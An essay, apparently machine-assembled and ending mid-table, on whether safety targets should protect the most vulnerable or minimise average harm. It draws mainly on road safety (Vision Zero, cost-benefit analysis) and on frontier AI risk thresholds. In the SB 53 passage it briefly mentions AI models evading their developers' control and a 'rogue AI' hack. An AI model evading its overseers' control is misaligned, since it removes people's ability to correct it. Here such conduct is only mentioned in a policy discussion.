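# Should AI safety targets protect the most vulnerable people or the average outcome?

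## What a safety target is and how an average can hide who gets hurt

A safety target is a stated level of harm or risk that a system must not exceed, with a rule for whose harm counts and how to add it up. Regulators in dangerous industries have used such targets for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects these figures for comparison with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At the time, the developers of these models did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept.

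Setting a safety target means accepting that some risk will remain. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, because avoiding all harm is rarely feasible, and then asks to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations. These questions are awkward because harm seldom falls evenly. A driverless car can hit pedestrians and cyclists who will never ride in one, and children and people in crisis use the same chatbots as everybody else. Whoever sets the target can try to reduce average harm or protect the people most at risk. Often one measure does both, and the dispute is about the cases where it doesn't.

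### Five choices inside a target

Anyone who writes a safety target has to decide which harms count, whose harms count, how to add them up, what to compare them with, and what level to allow. People tend to argue about the level, but the other four decisions can matter just as much.

Safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to physical health first and damage to property second, and have more recently added damage to psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI would also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy. Habli takes these seriously but sees physical and psychological harm as the kinds that established safety methods can help control. On that narrower view, serious harm means death or a physical or psychological injury with lasting loss of health.

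California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models, defines "catastrophic risk" in a way that leaves out serious harm to individuals. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, the term means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A thousand chatbot users could come to serious harm one at a time without meeting this definition, because each incident is counted separately. Developers must separately report any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, but that covers only one kind of failure. Larger harms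 can also fall outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which the legislator Scott Wiener called a mistake.

A safety target also has to define whose harm counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard from the engineering association IEEE that lists the parties an autonomous vehicle might affect, from drivers and pedestrians to taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Most targets are narrower. American nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant for one purpose and the population within 50 miles for another. Koessler and colleagues doubt that a geographical boundary would make sense for AI companies, because they serve the whole world. They suggest defining the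 boundary by cause instead, which might include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but exclude harm to workers whose jobs AI takes over.

Averages can hide who gets hurt because they add up harm across people. In technical work, "risk" usually means expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person comes to harm over a stated period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the difference with a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the second. A rule that minimises expected deaths therefore favours exposing the single person, who will very likely die, to spare a hundred others a 1 per cent risk each. Many people would find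 that unfair, but the rule doesn't take fairness into account.

A limit on a total can also hide an increase in one of its parts. American regulators of rocket launches used to set three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, on the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million on all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, rising from 90 in a million to 100, but a launch whose risk came almost entirely from debris could now pass at more than three times the old debris limit. In the same way, a limit on the total risk to three groups of people lets one group's risk rise as long as the others' falls.

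Regulators often set limits on "societal risk" alongside individual risk. They use the term to mean the chance that a single event, such as an explosion at a chemical works, kills many people, not the total number of people harmed in a year.

Developers of frontier AI increasingly talk about marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk relative to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disagree on the baseline. Some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one or a competitor's, the absolute level of risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. European transport regulation has a related principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This baseline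 is firmer, but it still has to specify whose risk must not increase.

Finally, a safety target needs a level. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators set one: they look at the risks people already accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy. Many have set the same limit on individual risk, one in a million per year, but their limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. This hundred-thousandfold spread gives little reason to think that anyone has found the right level.

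Frontier AI mostly has no set level for how much harm is too much. Developers instead rely on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do certain things. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define their own thresholds. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, California had no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

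### Three sources of vulnerability

A vulnerable party is someone more likely than others to be harmed by the same event, or less able to avoid it or recover from it. Some older safety targets already account for this. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. People in these places are all more vulnerable than most, but largely for different reasons, which it helps to separate.

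Some people are more vulnerable because their bodies are weaker. A car that bruises an adult may kill a small child at the same speed. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, cites research that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old.

A condition or situation can have the same effect on someone who is physically strong. A chatbot's careless reply about self-harm may be harmless to most users but dangerous to one in a mental health crisis. This kind of vulnerability can be temporary, and the same user might have been in no danger a month earlier, so a developer cannot rely on age or diagnosis to identify who is vulnerable.

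The third source is lack of choice. A bystander is someone exposed to a system's risks who neither uses it nor chose the exposure, like a pedestrian on a street where driverless cars operate. Even if she is fit and alert, she can't decide, as a passenger can, that the ride isn't worth the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to make such exposure fair, in which people exchange risks. I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both gain from the arrangement. This argument is weaker for someone who only walks.

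One person can have all three. For example, a frail man with dementia might wander into the road in front of a driverless taxi. His bones break easily, his dementia keeps him from judging the danger, and nobody asked him whether the taxis should be there.

The label "vulnerable" needs to be used carefully. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) traces how research ethics came to apply it to whole groups, such as the very sick or the economically disadvantaged. Critics called this too narrow, because it reduced vulnerability to an inability to give informed consent, and too broad, because in time nearly everyone had the label. The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed treating vulnerability as layers, with one person able to have several at once. Rogers and colleagues build on this with overlapping categories. Inherent vulnerability comes from having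 a body and depending on others, and situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. They add "pathogenic" vulnerability, which includes cases where a policy meant to protect people leaves them worse off. For example, keeping children and pregnant women out of medical studies protected them from the studies' risks but left doctors with too little information about how to treat them.

Robert Goodin, whose view Rogers and colleagues discuss, argues that if your interests are vulnerable to my choices, I have a duty to protect them, whether or not I agreed to it. The duty grows with how much my choices can affect you, and for Goodin it makes no difference how you came to depend on me. Eva Kittay disagrees, and she seems right, at least about technology. A company that puts a new kind of car on the road has created a risk to pedestrians, so it has a greater responsibility to protect them than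 a passer-by who happens to be able to help.

### One town, two systems

A change that reduces total injuries can still raise the risk to some people, as an invented example shows. Each year, 100,000 car occupants and 10,000 pedestrians are exposed to traffic in a town, and 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians are seriously injured. The town can adopt one of two automated driving systems. System A would change the yearly injuries to 30 occupants and 30 pedestrians, and System B to 60 occupants and 12 pedestrians. Suppose that the injuries are equally bad, that everyone within a group runs the same risk, and that nobody belongs to both groups.

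| | Today | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants seriously injured per year | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Pedestrians seriously injured per year | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 72 |
| Risk per 1,000 occupants | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Risk per 1,000 pedestrians | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |

Individual risk is the number of people injured divided by the number exposed. For pedestrians today, that is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 2 per 1,000, which is two and a half times the occupants' risk of 0.8 per 1,000.

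A prevents more serious injuries in total, 40 a year compared with B's 28. But A raises each pedestrian's risk of serious injury by half, from 2 to 3 per 1,000, and leaves pedestrians with ten times the occupants' risk. B lowers the risk for both groups, by a quarter for occupants and two fifths for pedestrians.

The average hides this because there are so few pedestrians. Across all 110,000 people, the risk falls from about 0.91 per 1,000 today to 0.55 under A and 0.65 under B. Under A, each pedestrian's risk rises by 1 per 1,000 and each occupant's falls by 0.5. But pedestrians are only one eleventh of the population, so their increase adds just 0.09 to the average, while the occupants' decrease subtracts 0.45. Both systems would meet a requirement that the new system cause less harm overall than what it replaces, sometimes called a positive risk balance. Only B would pass if the same requirement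 applied to each group separately.

Choosing B over A spares 18 pedestrians a year, but it also leaves 30 occupants with serious injuries that A would have prevented, and those injuries matter just as much. The objection to A also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody belongs to both groups. If everyone in town split their time between driving and walking in the same proportions, A would give every one of them the lower risk, and it would be hard to object to.

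Real cases are less neat, but the pattern does occur. In Britain in the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from the domestic and other use of gas, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000. That is below the one in a million that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, treats as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on their gas heating, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than the average. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by HSE, explains that public concern about such cases in effect overrode the averaged numbers, and that HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

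Goodall found a smaller version of the problem in a patent for automated vehicles. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car, since a crash with the small car would presumably be less severe. Each shift is trivial, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without being asked. Goodall argues that treating every life as equal, though it seems fair, doesn't account for who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.

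The town's target could favour A, because it leaves fewer people seriously injured, or B, because it does not make occupants safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Under Vision Zero, the road safety policy Sweden adopted in 1997, no death or serious injury is acceptable, so neither 60 a year nor 72 could be the final goal. Under cost-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable when its benefits are worth more, so A would ordinarily be the better choice if the two systems cost the same. A third position first limits the risk to the most exposed person and only then compares totals. It would rule out A and allow B if the limit were between 1.2 and 3 per 1,000.

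## Vision Zero: no death or serious injury is acceptable

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997. Tingvall and Haworth explained the policy to an Australian audience in *Vision Zero* (1999). Claes Tingvall had earlier played a decisive part in creating it at Sweden's road authority. They start from the ethical rule that it can never be acceptable for people to die or be seriously injured while moving within the road transport system. They count an injury as serious if the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. They add that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society".

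Railways and airlines already worked to something like this rule. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from a Swedish ministry memorandum, compared deaths per billion kilometres travelled in the early 1990s. The figure was 44.6 for pedestrians and 5.8 for car drivers, but 0.07 for the state railway and zero for commercial airlines. The paper attributed the gap partly to design, because engineers had developed railways and airlines on the premise that no accident should cause serious injury, whereas road safety depended on people behaving sensibly and always making the right decision.

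Swedish traffic law at the time required road users to take care but placed no corresponding duty on the people who designed the system. Vision Zero changed this, at least in principle, by making the designers, including road authorities and vehicle manufacturers, always ultimately responsible for the system's safety. Road users are responsible for following the designers' rules. If they fail to because they don't know the rules, don't accept them or can't follow them, or if injuries happen anyway, the designers must take further steps. Tingvall and Haworth also state this as an ethical rule that designers must do what is necessary to avoid a similar event whenever someone dies or is seriously injured.

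Under Vision Zero, a drunk driver who kills someone is still to blame, but the designers also have to ask why the car would start for someone who is drunk. One remedy is an alcohol interlock, which keeps the engine off until the driver passes a breath test.

The designers' duty remains moral rather than legal. In *Vision Zero*, Belin and Tillgren traced the attempt between 1997 and 2009 to write that duty into Swedish law. Almost everyone had supported the goal, but conflicts broke out once road authorities saw that they would bear the costs while the benefits went to all road users. The government eventually declined to legislate.

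### From human tolerance to a speed limit

Vision Zero derives speed limits from what the human body can bear. Tingvall and Haworth assume that people will keep making mistakes and that some crashes will therefore always happen. Whether a crash injures someone depends on the mechanical force that reaches the body. The designer therefore has to make sure that no foreseeable crash exposes anyone to a force above the tolerance limit, which is the greatest force a person can take without serious harm.

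The designer can do this either by making a type of crash impossible, for instance with a barrier between opposing lanes, or by keeping its force below the limit. Force depends heavily on speed, so the second option means working out, for each type of crash that could still happen, the highest speed at which the people involved would escape serious injury. That speed becomes the maximum wherever such a crash is possible. Tingvall and Haworth give the following long-term maximums, which assume the best current practice in vehicle design and that everyone wears a seat belt.

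| Type of road and traffic | Highest travel speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 |
| Cars can hit each other from the side, as at a junction | 50 |
| Cars can collide head-on | 70 |
| Neither side impacts nor head-on impacts can happen | 100 or more |

The speeds increase with how much protection people have. Pedestrians have none, so the speed is lowest where people walk. The speeds also differ more in energy than in km/h, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A car at 50 km/h has nearly 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h.

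On a country road where cars travel at 90 km/h with only a painted line between the two directions, a head-on crash is foreseeable, and its force would be more than the occupants' bodies can withstand. The designer can lower the speed limit to 70 km/h or install a central barrier, which allows a limit of 100 km/h if side impacts are also impossible. In 1998, Sweden began converting such roads to a 2+1 design, which has three lanes and a barrier. The middle lane alternates between directions so that drivers can still overtake. The design reduces deaths by around 80 per cent.

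As the example shows, Vision Zero allows people to travel at any speed that the road and the vehicle can make safe. A society that wants more speed has to pay for better roads and cars, and may not trade lives for speed. Tingvall and Haworth contrast this with the usual principle, by which planners weigh life against mobility and other benefits.

The speeds in the table are less exact than they appear. Tingvall and Haworth themselves describe injury as a dose-response relationship, in which more force brings more risk, and Belin and colleagues draw it as a curve rising to 100 per cent. Such a curve may have no clear point where a safe force becomes dangerous. Someone then has to decide how much remaining risk is small enough to ignore, the sort of judgement a rule of zero seemed to avoid.

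The curve also varies from person to person. Belin and colleagues note that researchers had measured it separately for different age groups, yet the table has one speed for all pedestrians. Since older pedestrians are more likely to die in a crash, a speed that suits the typical pedestrian could be too high for them. Setting the speed for the frailest person likely to cross the road might mean going well under 30 near a nursing home.

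### What Vision Zero tolerates

Vision Zero largely does not target minor crashes. Many countries with the policy have replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to cause more collisions, but far fewer deaths and serious injuries because drivers have to slow down. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction may well have more accidents than a dangerous one.

Critics have objected that a policy aimed at the gravest injuries neglects lesser injuries and damage to property. Belin and colleagues reported that between 60,000 and 80,000 people a year were injured on Swedish roads in the mid-1990s, of whom 12,000 to 15,000 went to hospital. Damage to property was the largest single cost of traffic accidents in 1995, at 5.7 billion kronor out of 14.8 billion. It seems right to put death and lasting disability first while there is still so much of both, but a broken wrist that heals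 should count for something, and Vision Zero has no rule for how much.

Vision Zero also sets no date for reaching zero. Belin and colleagues thought it neither possible nor particularly meaningful to say when Sweden would reach the goal or what it would cost. The interim targets do have dates. Sweden aimed for no more than 220 deaths in 2020, and *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), gives the current target as no more than 133 in 2030.

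A government can set an interim target of 133 deaths and still hold that no death is acceptable, if it sets the goal at zero first and compromises afterwards. In economic policy, governments usually compromise first. They would like to have no unemployment, but they weigh that against their other aims and then adopt a rate they consider realistic. With manslaughter, the goal comes first. Police forces aim for no killings rather than an economically optimal number, and they compromise afterwards, when there isn't enough money to prevent every killing.

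Vision Zero treats road deaths like manslaughter, in that no number of them is acceptable. Its supporters don't propose to stop all traffic tomorrow, though the rule would require that if applied literally. They accept that limited money and public opposition will leave some roads dangerous for years. But they regard each such compromise as a temporary failure that someone has to fix, not as the best available balance. Planners therefore have to return to it, whereas they could stop looking for improvements if they believed it was optimal.

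Swedish planners continued to weigh costs under Vision Zero. The 1997 memorandum lists a value of 12.9 million kronor for preventing a death, for use in investment calculations, and leaves how Vision Zero should affect such sums for later discussion. This flexibility makes the policy workable, but Vision Zero doesn't specify how large a compromise may be or how long it can last and still count as temporary. A government could therefore keep the goal and postpone installing barriers every year without formally breaking the rule.

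### Zero compared with a percentage

Britain appears to have taken the opposite approach. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) sets a target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65 per cent by 2035, compared with the average for 2022 to 2024. In 2024 the total was 29,467, including 1,602 deaths. If the baseline is close to that, Britain could meet its target with about 10,000 people still killed or seriously injured each year.

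Living Streets, a walking charity, objected on the day of publication in *The vision should be for zero people to lose their lives* (2026) that nobody should accept a certain number of deaths. Emmit Nelson, who chaired a task force on accidents in the American construction industry, had made a similar argument about workplaces. He imagined a company with 100 employees that had five serious lost-time injuries in one year and whose owner set a goal of two for the next. Nelson argued that on the first working day of January, all 100 employees can think it acceptable for them to get hurt, because the company hasn't yet had two injuries that year.

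Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher and one of Vision Zero's most persistent critics, doubts that aiming for zero makes much difference, because people can only do their best whether they want to reduce serious accidents as far as possible or end them altogether. She is probably right about a road engineer's daily work, but the two goals differ once a government meets its target. A British minister who achieves the 65 per cent reduction has succeeded, while a Swedish minister who cuts deaths to 133 has reached a milestone but must still treat those 133 deaths as failures.

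Even so, the two countries' approaches are closer than their headline figures make them seem. The British strategy also states a long-term ambition that nobody should be killed or seriously injured, and Sweden also has interim targets. Both countries combine a goal of zero with a percentage or a count, and they differ mainly in which they put first.

A percentage target can do more for vulnerable people than a goal of zero in one respect, because it can be set higher for them. Britain set a separate and stricter target for children under 16, a 70 per cent reduction. A goal of zero can't be made stricter for children because it is already as strict as possible for everyone. Only the interim targets can favour one group, and Sweden's headline interim target is a single total.

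### How far it is a rule for the most vulnerable

In street design, Vision Zero clearly favours the most vulnerable. Belin and colleagues wrote that engineers should base the design of roads and streets on the safety needs of the most vulnerable groups of road users. The speed limit on a street that cars share with pedestrians is therefore 30 km/h, even if hundreds of drivers pass for every pedestrian. The tolerance limit applies however few pedestrians there are, whereas a planner who added up everyone's interests might conclude that the drivers' time outweighed a small risk to a few pedestrians.

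Road authorities usually find dangerous places by counting crashes, which works badly where there are few people to hit. Tingvall and Haworth propose instead rating each road on its roadsides, lane separation, junctions and treatment of unprotected road users, and comparing the result with the speeds in the table. A crossing could then fail before anyone had been hurt there. The number of road users still matters when the authority decides what to fix first, since Tingvall and Haworth suggest using traffic volume to show how important each change is.

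The overall goal, by contrast, counts every death and serious injury alike, whether the victim is a child on foot or a middle-aged man in a large car, so a planner choosing between two measures will favour the one that prevents more of them. Sweden's earlier goals demanded more for vulnerable road users. From 1982, parliament asked for a continuous fall in the total number of people killed and injured, a falling risk for every category of road user, and a larger fall for pedestrians and cyclists than for motorists. It also wanted special attention for children.

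In the invented town, the older goals would have excluded System A because it raises the risk to pedestrians. System B would have met them because it lowers the risk to pedestrians more than the risk to occupants. Vision Zero allows A's distribution of harm as an interim step, and A leaves 12 fewer people seriously injured than B.

A designer who followed the speed table would still not accept A unchanged. Thirty seriously injured pedestrians a year would suggest that its cars were going too fast where people walk. The designer would have to slow the cars down or keep them away from pedestrians, and the town might end up with fewer injuries in both groups than under either system. Passengers would have longer journeys. Vision Zero often avoids a conflict between two groups' safety by reducing mobility instead. It is less helpful when the town can afford only one change this year and has to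 decide whose injuries to prevent first.

Sweden's latest figures show both the strengths of the approach and its gaps. *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (Trafikanalys, 2026), the official road injury statistics, reports 203 deaths in 2025. Nearly half of those killed, 95, were not protected by a car, lorry or bus, including 28 motorcyclists, 27 pedestrians and 25 cyclists. All nine children who died were among these 95. But the risk of dying has fallen more for children aged 7 to 14 than for any other age group. People under 18 made up about 12 per cent of deaths in the late 1980s and around 5 per cent over the past decade.

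Older people have gained less protection than the principle would suggest. Those over 65 made up 39 per cent of the deaths, and people aged 75 and over have the highest risk of any age group. Slower cars can't prevent some of these deaths. Of the 25 cyclists who died, 11 had collided with a motor vehicle, while the others fell or crashed on their own, or hit another cyclist or unprotected road user. The table of speeds is based on what a car can do to a person, so it doesn't help a 78-year-old who falls off her bicycle on ice. The duty to prevent a similar event still applies to her, but meeting it means winter maintenance and helmets.

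### Unrealistic, paternalistic, unfairly policed

Many people at first think Vision Zero can't be achieved. In the mid-2000s, researchers interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, and most called the goal important but unrealistic. Some thought a vision nobody could achieve was meaningless, while others thought Vision Zero was still the only morally acceptable goal.

There is good evidence that current methods would not reduce road deaths to zero. The Safe System approach to road safety shares Vision Zero's premise that people make mistakes and that roads and vehicles should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. In *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, Elvik estimated that deaths in Norway would fall by 50 to 70 per cent if speed limits, road design, maintenance, vehicles and road users' behaviour all fully met Safe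 System principles. He calls this estimate conservative, but even a 70 per cent fall would leave almost a third of the deaths.

The usual reply is that a goal can be worth having even if people can only get closer to it. Nobody expects to abolish injustice, but few would replace that aim with a target for an acceptable amount of it. In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) compared the Swedish policy with an independently developed list of criteria for rational goals and concluded that it was not irrational. A goal should normally be precise enough to guide action, and the policy is precise about the direction (fewer deaths and serious injuries) and the end point (none), though it sets no deadline.

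This doesn't quite answer a psychological version of the objection. Experiments on goal-setting suggest that people try harder as a goal gets more difficult, until they get frustrated and give up. Critics of zero-harm campaigns in mining and construction say this happens there. Interim targets are a sensible protection against it on the roads, since a road engineer can see whether deaths are on course for 133 even if zero is far off. They work less well if the country keeps missing them.

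Other critics think people should be free to take risks. Elvebakk points out that skiing, swimming and fishing kill people every year without many calls for regulation, because we accept risk as part of the activity. She thinks that driving, for most people, also belongs to this private sphere. She also argues that a device like the alcohol interlock goes further than a law, because a driver can break a law and take the consequences, while the interlock makes the forbidden act physically impossible.

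This objection is weak when applied to drivers who endanger others. Most people use the roads because they need to get to work, not for the thrill, and many of the dead were driving or walking carefully when somebody else hit them. A speed limit or an interlock restricts the driver mainly to protect the people around him, which is not paternalism. Defenders of Vision Zero sometimes conclude that the whole objection fails.

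That is too quick, because seat belts and cycle helmets mostly protect the person who wears them. Belin and colleagues include helmets on every cyclist in their picture of safe traffic, and Tingvall and Haworth want cars with seat-belt interlocks because, they say, it may be unrealistic to build a road that is safe for unbelted occupants. The same logic could apply widely. If designers are responsible for every serious injury, including those that users bring on themselves, they have a strong motive to control what users do. How objectionable that control is depends on the means. A full seat-belt reminder system, for example, makes a persistent noise but leaves drivers free to ignore it. In one study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 98.9 per cent wore a belt in cars with such a system, compared with 82.3 per cent in cars with no reminder.

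The most serious complaint about Vision Zero's fairness comes from New York, which in 2014 became the first American city to adopt it. Do Jun Lee, who studied the city's delivery cyclists, found that in 2017 police confiscated more than 900 of their electric bicycles and the authorities issued nearly 1,800 criminal court summonses over such bikes. Most of the riders were immigrants, and any who missed a court date would face an arrest warrant. Lee found no credible evidence that their bicycles were causing serious injuries. City officials had not included the riders in discussions about street safety.

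Defenders reply that this was a failure of policing, not of Vision Zero, and they are right about the policy as written. It disregards minor crashes, so it gives no reason to hunt for minor offences. It also places ultimate responsibility on designers, who might have asked why delivery cyclists had no safe route through Manhattan. These cyclists were among the people the policy should have protected, since they ride unshielded among cars and lorries. Their case fits what Rogers and colleagues call pathogenic vulnerability, in which a policy meant to protect people leaves them worse off.

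But the way supporters present Vision Zero may have made this harder to stop. Adonia Lugo, an American writer on cycling and race, argued that calling it the only ethical choice shames those who disagree into silence, including people with good reason to fear more police on their streets. She would begin by asking residents what safety means to them and whose safety planners have in mind. An absolute goal does not settle these questions, and its moral force can discourage people from asking them.

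Rune Elvik has also argued that governments would save more lives by spending the money elsewhere, which is the central argument for cost-benefit analysis.

### The record since 1997

Deaths on Swedish roads fell by 62 per cent, from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, which Trafikanalys reports is the lowest figure since the Second World War. Deaths per inhabitant have fallen by 71 per cent since 2000. The totals slightly overstate the decline because they have systematically excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket counted 21 suicides in 2024, so including them would not change the decline much.

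Sweden met its interim target for 2020, with 204 deaths against a limit of 220, although that was the first year of the pandemic. The next target, 133 deaths by 2030, looks harder to meet. Sweden would have to cut deaths by about a third in five years, from 203, and in 2024 it was already behind schedule.

Supporters regard results like these as proof that Vision Zero works. In *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) write that experience has shown "again and again" that the approach can reduce deaths and serious injuries if people apply it systematically. Two of the handbook's four editors, Belin and Tingvall, helped write the 1997 memorandum, so they are not neutral judges.

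One reason for caution is that deaths were already falling before Sweden adopted the policy. They fell from 904 in 1989 to about 525 in 1996, or by about 7.5 per cent a year, more than twice the average of about 3.4 per cent a year from 1997 to 2025. Belin and colleagues attributed most of the fall up to 1995 to a halt in traffic growth and a marked decline in the number of young drivers, partly because petrol had become more expensive. They warned that deaths might rise again as the economy recovered. However, the comparison depends on the starting year. Deaths had risen during the 1980s, and from 1982, when there were 758, to 1996 they fell by an average of about 2.6 per cent a year, which is somewhat slower than the fall since 1997.

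Unlike Sweden, Britain relied on percentage targets, although London has its own version of Vision Zero. Dollimore notes in *Road safety reboot* (2026), an article for the charity Cycling UK, that British casualties fell by nearly 50 per cent between 1997 and 2010, so a country could make rapid progress without making zero its main goal. But the Department for Transport says the number of people killed or seriously injured has plateaued since 2010, and the new strategy is the first in over a decade. Its *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2026) show 3 per cent fewer deaths in 2025 but 4 per cent more people killed or seriously injured. This might suggest that a lasting goal like Sweden's keeps governments working on road safety after a target expires, but one country's plateau can have many causes.

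International rankings don't settle the matter. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) gives the European Commission's final figures for 2025. Sweden and Norway had the lowest rates, at 19 deaths per million residents each, against an average of 43 for the EU, Serbia and the European Free Trade Association countries. Denmark had 24. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which also have versions of Vision Zero, each had 34, nearly twice Sweden's rate. In 2024 the UK ranked fourth in Europe, so at most three of these six countries ranked above it that year.

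Results for a single year or a small area are even weaker evidence. Gotland, a Swedish island county, had no road deaths in 2025, but over the past ten years it has had one of the highest death rates of any Swedish county relative to its population. Its population is so small that a year without deaths can be luck. Chance can also raise the number of deaths. Norway, which adopted its own zero vision around 2000, shared the lowest death rate in Europe in 2025, then had its worst first nine months in ten years. Sundby (2026), in *Ulykker på veiene*, reported 95 deaths by the end of September, 11 more than a year earlier. Deaths in head-on collisions rose from 26 to 38. Central barriers prevent these crashes, so part of the problem may be roads that Norway has not yet rebuilt.

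It is hard to establish whether Vision Zero itself reduces deaths and serious injuries, and better statistics alone won't solve the problem. Countries that adopt the policy tend to care about road safety already, and might have improved without it. Cars have also become safer everywhere. The policy combines barriers, speed limits, roundabouts and vehicle technology, but the mix differs by country, and some countries adopt the name with few of the measures.

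Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, tried to address some of these problems. They defined the main elements of the approach in measurable terms and used statistical models to relate them to changes over time in the number of people killed or seriously injured in Norway. The results broadly matched the theory's predictions. They say the models do not support a causal interpretation, but still consider it highly likely that Norway improved more with the approach than it would have without it. Their judgement is somewhat more credible because Elvik is one of Vision Zero's best-known critics.

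The evidence is stronger for particular measures than for the policy as a whole. A central barrier prevents head-on crashes, and engineers can compare the same stretch of road before and after installing one. Some of these measures might have been adopted without the policy, and seat belts and helmets were in use long before 1997. The ethical rule added a reason to install barriers even on roads where a planner would once have accepted the remaining deaths in exchange for mobility.

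## Cost-benefit analysis: accept the risk that is worth its benefits

Cost-benefit analysis judges a measure by whether its total benefits exceed its total costs, usually measuring both in money. A planner who uses it might leave a quiet country road without a central barrier because the money would prevent more deaths elsewhere, even knowing that someone will probably die on that road.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis start from the fact that a government has a limited amount of money to spend on safety. If it spends $60 million to prevent one death on the roads when hospitals could have prevented ten with the same money, nine more people die than had to. Nobody can name these nine people, and nobody will investigate their deaths as a failure of road policy, but their lives count as much as the one saved on the road. On this view, an official who refuses to weigh costs still trades some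 lives for others, but without checking how many. Some advocates of driverless cars similarly argue that delaying the cars would cause deaths.

Cost-benefit analysis can also justify more safety than governments provide. Elvik (1999) compared five road safety strategies for Norway, where about 300 people a year were dying on the roads. He estimated that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 deaths a year, whereas continuing with existing policy would bring no improvement.

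### Putting a value on a small risk

To compare a barrier's benefit with its cost, an analyst needs to put a monetary value on each death it prevents. When American analysts first did this in the 1960s and 1970s, they used the income the person would have earned, as the think tank R Street explains. This method gave almost no value to preventing a pensioner's death.

Analysts now start from what people would pay to make their own lives slightly safer. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it from surveys and from markets, for instance from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

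The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. The method comes from its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, which put the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes.

The $14.2 million figure applies only to small risks spread over many people, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for that sum. Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so a strict application of the method would value their lives more highly. American agencies generally avoid this by using one figure for everyone a regulation affects, so the calculation reflects the principle that every life counts the same as well as what people would pay.

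Suppose a road authority is considering four measures for a dangerous stretch of road. The figures below are invented, cover the whole life of each measure, and leave out injuries and delays to traffic. The figures in each row are for adding that measure once the authority has taken the ones above it.

| Measure | Cost ($ million) | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit ($ million) | Benefit minus cost ($ million) |
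|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit with cameras | 4 | 2 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Central barrier | 15 | 3 | 42.6 | 27.6 |
| Raised crossings with lights | 12 | 1 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Footbridge | 30 | 0.5 | 7.1 | −22.9 |

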